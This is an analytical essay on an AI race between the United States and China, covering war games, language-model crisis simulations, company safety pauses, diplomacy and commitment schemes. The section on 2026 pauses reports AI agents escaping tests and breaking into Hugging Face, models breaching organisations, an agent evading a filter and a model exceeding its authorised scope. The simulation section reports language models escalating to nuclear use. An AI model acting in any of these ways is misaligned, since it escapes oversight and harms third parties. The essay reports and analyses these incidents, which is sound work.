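None of these past leads could be copied as easily as software. A spy could not steal a battleship or an army, and even the bomb was hard to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design closely. The Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to build it, because it had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce the plutonium. Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviets one or two years.

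A thief who stole an AI model's parameters would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it. Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, which does not require theft. This should make a lead less frightening than the nuclear monopoly was, because a rival that expects to copy the leader's model has less to gain by attacking. But if the leader then blocked copying, the rival might face a sudden shift in power that the slower races of the past did not produce.

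Copying also limits what an attack can accomplish. Israel delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by destroying one reactor, but a developer can keep copies of a model in several countries, so bombing a data centre might destroy only computing power and leave the model intact. A leader that attacked a rival to preserve its monopoly would have to destroy every copy of the rival's model, or enough of the rival's chips to make the copies useless.

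Researchers could not easily add AI to the existing statistics. They usually estimate a country's power from its population, soldiers, military spending, energy use and steel production. Two countries with the same figures could be years apart in AI, and a new model could change the balance between them without changing any of those figures.

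## War games and simulated crises

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of a decisive lead in AI, so researchers have used war games to study the situation. Players take roles such as a president or the head of a company, and a moderator decides the consequences of their choices. Some games set rival teams against each other, and others ask a single committee for advice on a crisis. A few are experiments that change one feature of the crisis between groups of players and compare the results.

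### Racing in Intelligence Rising

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge helped develop Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about an AI race. The game typically has four teams representing technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The teams compete to develop "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change human life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

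Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) draw lessons from 43 games played over four years. They rely on the experience of the games' facilitators, so they mainly report recurring patterns rather than measured rates of cooperation or attack.

In the war games, companies usually end up racing each other. They stress safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally", in the words of the games' developers. Most mathematical race models also predict that competitors will cut safety, but the models don't include this deception. A government that relies on what companies tell it could therefore think a race is safer than it is.

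In the war games, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and Axios reports that this has worried the developers more over time. Players evidently find preventive attack a natural option. But the pattern does not show how far behind those governments were, so it cannot establish whether a follower is more dangerous when it is close to the leader or when it has almost no chance of catching up.

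Players often negotiate international agreements but have trouble making them last. Governments tend to react slowly to new technology, and elections disrupt long-term American strategy. Facilitators found the teams playing China more consistent and more rational about reducing risks. That may be true of China, but it may also reflect how players imagine the Chinese government.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes another exercise, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Both sides believed that reaching AGI first would bring them enormous power. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator decided that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. A real embargo might have that effect, or it might make China more cautious, since a war could destroy the Taiwanese factories that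 make the most advanced chips.

### Advising an American president

In the "Day After AGI" exercises run by the research organisation RAND, all the players act as senior American national security officials, who discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, the players respond to a possible Chinese lead, after intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, they respond to a claimed American lead, after a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks for government support.

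The players' recommendations depended on what they believed about AGI. Players who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. They also considered more seriously options that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

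This result fits the race models, in which a country has more reason to accelerate if coming first is worth much more than coming second. However, RAND did not assign the beliefs at random. Someone who already favoured a hard line towards China might have found it easier to believe in a large first-mover advantage, partly because it justified that policy.

Many proposals were meant to speed up American development. Players often suggested investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some options would have given AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. The players also had trouble judging the claims they were given. They wanted the government to be able to establish quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage, because a Chinese deadline or a company's announcement didn't prove that it did.

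Two Moonshots shows what American advisers might ask for, but it has no opposing Chinese team, so it cannot show how Beijing would react to their advice. An American plan to catch up might lead China to negotiate, spend even more or attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players face a cyberattack by AI that has escaped human control and struggle to identify who is responsible. The scenario exposes a problem for any policy of deterring a lead by threatening sabotage, although it is not itself about a rival's lead. A government that could not tell a runaway program from a foreign attack might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

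### When one side can disable the other's nuclear command

An AI lead would be most dangerous to a nuclear-armed rival if it threatened the rival's ability to retaliate. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, tests a similar threat, using a cyber weapon instead of AI. In a crisis game with 580 players, the researchers varied whether a team had a secret way to break into its rival's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable.

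Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use their nuclear weapons. Teams with the cyber weapon were more dangerous, because they became overconfident and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Worryingly, though, vulnerability encouraged teams to automate the decision to launch or to delegate it to commanders in advance.

This is stronger evidence than the patterns from Intelligence Rising, because the researchers varied the balance of advantage themselves and compared the results. It supports Burdette and Demelash's view that the side with the advantage is more likely to attack. It also gives some support to the worry that a weaker side would hand more control to computers. But a side can repair a flaw in its command system after the crisis. A follower that expected to lose its deterrent permanently would have more reason to attack before that happened.

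A state could gain this kind of advantage well before anyone built AGI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that the more information a state can process with algorithms, the more likely it is to spot windows of opportunity against a rival. If the cyber game is a guide, a government might trust such an opportunity too much.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers can simulate crises more cheaply by having AI models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

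In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three quarters of those with a deadline, because it escalated sharply as time ran out. Formal models of repeated races also predict less restraint when both sides know which round is the last.

Human leaders might behave very differently. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined 26 American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The contrast with Payne's results is large enough to matter, although the comparison is rough because the crises differed.

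*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, more directly compares 214 national security experts with language models in the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices significantly. Telling the models that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, barely changed the results. Real leaders differ a great deal, and a simulation that barely responds to such differences leaves out much of what decides a crisis.

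NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares people with models in another way. Two committees with matching roles, one of people and one played entirely by OpenAI's GPT-4, each managed the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Both received the same background information, and human players acting for China responded to each committee separately. The comparison is fair for the opening moves, but after that the committees faced different situations because China had responded to them differently.

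A language model also has no country or office to lose. Its decisions come from patterns in its training text, which includes a great deal of fiction and strategic theory. Runs of the same model share its tendencies, so running it many times is not like testing many leaders. If a model is unusually sensitive to deadlines, a thousand runs will give a more precise estimate of that sensitivity but will not show whether any president shares it.

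### What the public would support

Surveys reach far more people than war games but require less of each participant. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans about two policies towards China. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened an arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate and avoid an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, so many people apparently did not see a conflict between them. A government could therefore find public support for whichever policy it proposed.

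The nearest evidence on attitudes to a preventive attack concerns nuclear weapons. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), asked Americans and Britons whether they would support a military strike on a country developing a nuclear bomb. Support was about 11 percentage points lower among Americans, and 13 among Britons, when they were told the country was a democracy, mainly because they felt less threatened by a democracy and had more moral objections to attacking one. This fits Fuhrmann's count of attacks on the nuclear programmes of countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, in which all the targets were undemocratic.

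Neither survey described a rival about to become dominant in AI. Respondents also don't face the consequences of their answers, and opinions can change quickly in a crisis. The surveys are most useful as evidence about domestic pressure on leaders, which might make it easier for an elected government to attack an autocratic rival's AI project than a democratic rival's.

### Why counts from games are not probabilities

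RAND says on the page for its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI that it has run hundreds of Day After simulations. RAND's Rich Girven writes that the aim is preparedness, not prediction, so the share of simulations that end in a recommendation to attack is not a reliable estimate of the chance of war.

One limitation is that most scenarios are run only a few times. If an outcome has a 60% chance of occurring in each run, it will occur in all of six runs about 5% of the time, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it was inevitable. If war had a 7% chance of breaking out in each game, there would be about a 4% chance of no war in 43 games. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is untrue if the same people play more than once or have heard how earlier games ended.

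The choice of players affects a war game's results even when the game is run many times. Suppose that 70% of people who believe in a large first-mover advantage would recommend aggressive action, compared with 20% of everyone else. If half the players were believers, 45% of players would recommend aggressive action. If only a tenth of a real government's advisers were believers, 25% of the advisers would. People who volunteer for an exercise about AGI probably take AGI more seriously than most officials do.

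Designers also choose which crises to present and how the world responds. Two Moonshots starts by giving players a 12-month Chinese deadline, although a real government might never receive such a clear warning. Players know that nobody will die and the session will end by a certain time, which may encourage them to try something dramatic. But they may also be more cautious than real leaders, because colleagues are watching and they have no voters to satisfy.

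Games are much better at showing how one decision leads to another than at estimating how likely an outcome is. War on the Rocks argues that how and why players decide matters as well as what they decide, and that the discussion afterwards is essential because players can explain their reasoning. A planner could learn from the TIME exercise that a chip embargo needs a plan for Taiwan, without believing that an embargo would start a war half the time.

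AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how a race to superintelligence might unfold, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In one tabletop game of an AI race, a power struggle broke out inside an American laboratory, and it became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. A formal model that treats each country as a single player would leave out such a struggle.

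An experiment could also measure the effect of the lead itself. Researchers could run the same crisis many times against real opponents, telling some groups that the rival was three months ahead and others that it was two years ahead. If the longer lead raised the share of groups that chose to attack from 30% to 50%, the researchers would need about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the six runs of Two Moonshots, but an organisation that has already run hundreds of simulations could easily run that many.

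## How companies and governments behaved in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 companies and governments faced some of the same choices as players in the war games, but with real revenue, security and reputations at stake. Their behavior provides evidence on three predictions. In most race models, a leader uses part of its lead to improve safety, and a follower with a chance of winning hurries. Bargaining theory suggests that rivals are more likely to reach a deal while the gap is small, because a follower far behind has little left to offer.

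### A company that will pause only when ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

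In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gradually reduces its precautions as its lead shrinks, whereas under Anthropic's rule the commitment to pause ends entirely once the lead is no longer significant.

The rule also works badly when two companies are about equally advanced. The Los Angeles Times describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the most advanced companies in the field. If both followed the same rule and neither was clearly ahead, neither would have to pause, even if both thought a pause was necessary and would welcome a joint one. This is the coordination game in the RAND model when the shared harm from racing is high.

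Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, applied the same argument to countries in September 2026. "You cannot do safety from second place," she said, adding that the United States had to stay ahead. Anthropic benefits commercially if officials accept this. A company in second place can still test its own models carefully, but the stronger part of her argument is that it has little control over how careful the leader is.

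### Pauses that followed accidents

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face alerted it, according to the Los Angeles Times. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during incorrectly set up tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

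Both companies then stopped some of their work. Much of what they stopped was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's later decisions.

| Company | What it stopped | What had just happened | How long |
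|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The Hugging Face break-in | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training evaded a filter and reached an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
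| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No new date reported |

The Press Trust of India traced OpenAI's September pause to the agent that evaded the filter on 20 September, whereas the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something its models had already done.

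A pause made possible by a lead would instead begin before anything had gone wrong, and a company further ahead could pause for longer. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model. In August it had also halted internal work on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stricter controls, after saying it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. But both decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in, when a second accident would have been especially embarrassing.

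A lead may still have made the pauses less risky. Two weeks is only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI also lost less ground to each other because both were holding back work that summer. Neither company gave up much, since OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Two companies' reactions to accidents are weak evidence about how leaders behave in general. Suppose a leading company would pause after such an accident 90% of the time if leads encourage caution, and 80% of the time if they make no difference, since customers and officials would be watching either way. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that leads encourage caution would raise that to only about 56% after seeing two independent pauses. The actual pauses are even weaker evidence because they were not independent,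 as each company knew about the other's troubles.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for AI progress to slow while America kept its lead. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

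The two leaders therefore moved together on the step that requires the least sacrifice, which is allowing evaluators inside their companies. Evaluators can report what a company is doing, but their presence does not oblige it to slow down. They could still make slowing down easier by exposing cheating sooner. No company promised to slow down unilaterally, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict.

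A slowdown would make the American lead harder to keep. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, a seven-month gap would close in 14 months. To prevent this, the United States would have to slow Chinese developers too, by agreement or by denying them chips and access to American models. An agreement that slowed both sides equally would preserve the gap, so Beijing could see it as a way to make China's second place permanent.

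President Trump rejected a slowdown for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times, he was concerned that regulation would make the United States lose ground to China. He and Amodei both want to preserve the American lead, but they disagree about how much of it the country can give up for safety.

### Whether followers hurried

Meta is the clearest American test of how a follower behaves, because its models have trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A follower that was simply hurrying would not have done this, although companies delay products for many reasons and citing safety makes them look good. Elon Musk,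 who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay, but he gave up nothing by doing so, and a follower gains if the leaders slow down.

In an April 2026 memo, reported by the Los Angeles Times in May, the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale and deliberately removing their safety protections. It did not accuse Beijing of approving this. The accusation comes from a rival government, but if it is correct, these trailing developers cut safety to gain speed, as theoretical models of AI competition predict.

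Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies could not move as fast as they might like. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, said that leaders of Chinese AI labs had complained of a shortage of computing power and that some thought they might never catch up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that money was a constraint as well as chips. He valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion each.

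The Chinese government has also taken some precautions. By September it had a process governing the release of advanced models, while the Trump administration had only come around to supporting a loose federal one over the summer. Release rules do not show how much risk a company takes inside its laboratory, where an agent can escape before the public sees it. Still, China is not behaving simply like a follower racing for superintelligence without regard for safety. Scott Kennedy of CSIS says that Chinese officials see several races, including one to spread AI through factories and robots, and a country that expects to win one of the others has less reason to take risks in the race for superintelligence.

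### Chips as a source of power and as something to trade

A January 2025 executive order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and the administration titled its July AI plan *Winning the Race*. Its policy on chip exports was less consistent. In April 2025 it required Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to get a licence before selling China the H20, a weakened chip. It reversed course in July, a decision that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to a deal on Chinese rare earth magnets. It later allowed licensed sales of the more powerful H200.

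The US government was therefore using chip controls both to preserve a lead and to get something in return for lifting them, and the two aims conflict. China has no reason to make concessions if it expects the controls to stay regardless, but lifting them in exchange for concessions would remove the protection they give the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, is more hawkish. Trump has acknowledged both views. In November he said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own.

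China has already reduced the value of what Washington can offer. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expected further curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, a restriction that slows China today will be worth less in later bargaining.

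On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This suggests that the administration did not intend to bargain the new rules away, although their timing might suggest that it wanted something to trade at the summit.

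### Why each side suspects a trap

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap".

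Sullivan was describing the other side's motives, but a follower has good reason for such suspicion because of the commitment problem. Export controls make the proposal look worse, because the country asking for restraint is already trying to slow its rival by other means. Sullivan's other, simpler explanation was that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so the dangers seemed remote to them.

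China has publicly made a similar complaint. In September 2026 its foreign ministry responded to the American debate on AI safety by accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". That November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The state-owned newspaper wanted cooperation to come first and competition to be kept within limits.

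Some American officials believe that China exaggerates how far behind it is to win concessions, and that it did so when it joined the World Trade Organization and in talks on hacking with the Obama administration. Remler doubts China's claims to be uninterested in AGI and unaware of the risks. Others in Washington doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

The two suspicions call for opposite remedies. China would want the United States, as the leader, to give something up first, such as export controls, while the United States would want proof that China was complying before giving up anything. In 1946, American and Soviet negotiators had the same dispute over who should take the first risk.

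### What the two governments have agreed

The talks since Geneva have produced several agreements but few details.

| Date | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meeting in Peru | Both sides agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | The leaders agree to begin official talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Trade talks, then a summit in Washington | The first AI dialogue under Trump, and agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
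| November 2026 | Meeting in Shenzhen | Spoken commitments to human control of military AI and to "joint guardrails" |

A week before the summit, Kennedy thought the September dialogue entirely unlikely, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, had discussed AI during their trade consultations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai had argued that using the trade teams, which met often and reliably, would have advantages but would tie AI more closely to export controls. The arrangement makes it easier to trade one issue for another, but a quarrel over chips could also stop the talks on safety.

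At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has said what counts as an incident or what each must tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. He suggested a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.

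Such a channel could ease the confusion that players faced in RAND's Robot Insurgency game. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could warn Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The warning would help only if Beijing believed it, and a real attacker would say the same thing. An honest report might also reveal what the leader's most advanced models can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend partly on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

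### What happened in November

Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep people in charge of the technology. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention the new chip rules, whereas export controls had dominated the talks in Geneva.

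The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that none of the written statements released after the meeting included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide what makes an operation major and how much a person must do to count as involved, since a commander who approves a machine's plan in two seconds might satisfy the wording without exercising any judgement.

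Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The statement was a notable change for a president who had opposed regulation for fear of helping China, but it did not restrict anyone. The incident channel had made little visible progress either. Two months after the September summit, The Straits Times still reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore it.

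The official dialogue was due to meet separately. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, gave the date as 27 November and reported that the teams were preparing through the trade channel. It remains unclear whether that round took place. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a more demanding subject than reporting accidents, because it could affect how fast each side moves.

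### Whether closeness or alarm better explains the talks

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the CFR, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any agreement. He suspects that September's modest results may already be near the most the two countries can achieve together. His view conflicts with the prediction that a small gap helps bargaining. It fits better with the model in *The IAEA Solution*, in which a pact can fail if the follower is either too close or too far behind.

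Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also links the talks to the gap, but he thinks the gap is growing. He said in September that China seemed readier to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he added that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. Some Chinese commentators instead told their readers that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July.

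Shared alarm better explains the timing. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that fear of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, led both governments to explore an emergency channel before the May summit. Chan says the Hugging Face break-in added to Chinese concern. In September China's spy chief published a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official thought it reflected what Xi's government was saying in private. A threat to the Party's rule gives Beijing its own reason to talk, whatever it thinks of American motives.

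But Mythos also showed how capable American AI had become. Remler said that many Chinese technologists admired it "to the point of despair". Mythos both frightened the two governments and made China look further behind, so we cannot tell from it which effect led them to hold talks. The two countries were also extending a tariff truce and holding frequent summits in the same months, and they may have put AI on the agenda partly because their leaders were already meeting.

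McGuire's explanation better accounts for what the agreements contain. Keeping AI away from nuclear command, reporting accidents and involving people in military decisions would all leave the gap in AI development almost unchanged, so neither side has had to risk its future position by trusting the other. Alarm was apparently enough to produce promises of this kind. A promise to limit training would be much harder to secure, because the follower might have to give up hope of catching up and the leader might have to give up part of its lead. Stokes's advice to put AGI on the diplomatic agenda would bring the two governments closer to considering such a promise.

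Researchers cannot yet determine how the size of an AI lead affects bargaining, because they have only one pair of AI powers and a few summits to study. The American lead, the fear of accidents, the tariff dispute and Trump's views also all changed within about a year, which makes their effects hard to separate. Chan's account would gain support if Chinese developers fell much further behind and Beijing then accepted limits on training. If Beijing accepted such limits while its developers were still six or seven months behind, McGuire's account would lose some support.

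## Proposals for making a leader's promises believable

Neither Washington nor Beijing would lose much if the other broke the promises it made about AI in 2026. A leader on course for a decisive advantage would have to make the harder promise not to threaten its rivals' survival even once it could. Patell and Guest call this policy "restraint" and examine how the United States could make it believable. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a rival that expects to survive American dominance has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

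### Why a dominant state's word is hard to trust

A penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter it after it became dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. For example, if AI made the American economy many times larger, losing a $100 billion deposit would hardly matter.

Leaders and their aims can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is what it privately wants, such as whether it would use its dominance to crush its rivals. Presidents leave office, and people may want more once they have the power to get it, but most models of signalling assume that a state's type never changes. No government has ever held a decisive advantage in AI, so a rival has no record to go by.

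In their model, even a follower that fully trusts the present leader should attack if p is greater than c/V, where p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, c is the follower's loss from a preventive war, and V is its loss from being crushed. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being crushed, it should attack when p is above 20%.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Companies face both problems on a smaller scale. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the late stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

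OpenAI's promise not to race a competitor that is safe enough and close enough to AGI would apply when OpenAI is behind, but it could help the leader to be careful. In most race models, a leader can take more precautions if it knows the team behind will not overtake it. However, OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and set no penalty for breaking the promise. OpenAI would also judge whether a competitor met the conditions.

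OpenAI was a young non-profit when it made the promise in 2018. By 2026 it was worth about $800 billion and had far more to lose by stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI now says it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had also removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026 with the clause intact, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

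### What different signals cost

A state can make a promise more believable by accepting a loss to back it. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of these losses, which is based on when the state bears them and whether its later conduct changes their size. They add foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that make it very hard or impossible for the leader to crush its rivals afterward.

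| Method | How it works | Example in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The leader pays later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | The leader pays now, whatever it does later | Expensive research on making AI obey published limits | An aggressive leader would pay too |
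| Installment cost | The leader pays later, whatever it does | Paying every year for outside audits of its AI | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible cost | The leader pays now and recovers the cost by keeping its word | Leaving chips in a country that could seize them | The deposit may be too small |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The leader gives up the ability to crush its rivals | AI that cannot or will not help with such an attack | Rivals cannot easily check it |

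To see why sunk costs fail as signals, suppose that dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing extra to a restrained one, and that either would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained leader would give up at most 20 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 70, because it would avoid the same loss and then gain 50. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so making it would not show that a leader is restrained. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

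Tying hands can work even if the follower does not know which kind of leader it faces. If the penalty for breaking the promise were more than 50, even an aggressive leader would keep it. A restrained leader who later turned aggressive would also keep it, unless the gains from dominance had grown in the meantime.

A penalty that large would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest expect that some penalty would remain, because the United States might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

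### How large a guaranteed share would have to be

In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, the rising side's chance of winning a war will jump from 50% to 90% next year, and attacking now is worth 3 to the declining side. If the declining side received all of this year's yield, which is worth 1, it would still be 2 short. The later yields are worth 9 today, so a 2/9 share of them, about 22%, would make up the difference. If it received only half of this year's yield, it would need about 28% of the later ones.

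A share of 22% keeps the peace only if the rising side can never withdraw it. If the guarantee might fail for good in any later year, perhaps because a new government takes office, 22% is not enough.

| Chance of failure each year | Share of later yields the declining side needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 26% or more | Even the whole yield is not enough |

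If the guarantee has a 10% risk of failing each year, it has roughly an even chance of lasting seven years, and the rising side has to promise more than twice as much as it would with a perfect guarantee.

The guarantee can be temporary if the declining side expects to recover. If the rising side's odds returned to 50% after two years of dominance, this year's yield would be enough to prevent an attack without any guarantee. If its dominance lasted ten years, the declining side would need about 18% of the yield in each of those years. Patell and Guest likewise note that a follower that expects to catch up in AI needs protection only until it does.

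### Building the promise into the AI

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that the specifications of American models require respect for other states' sovereignty. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. The government could publish changes to the specifications, audit any removal of this requirement and restrict access to models without it. An official who wanted to turn the AI against a rival would then face more obstacles, and colleagues would be more likely to notice.

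These steps would send a modest signal. A foreclosure guarantee would require developers to make every American model refuse such work, whoever asked. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would also need proof that the models it knew about had these limits and that there were no secret models without them.

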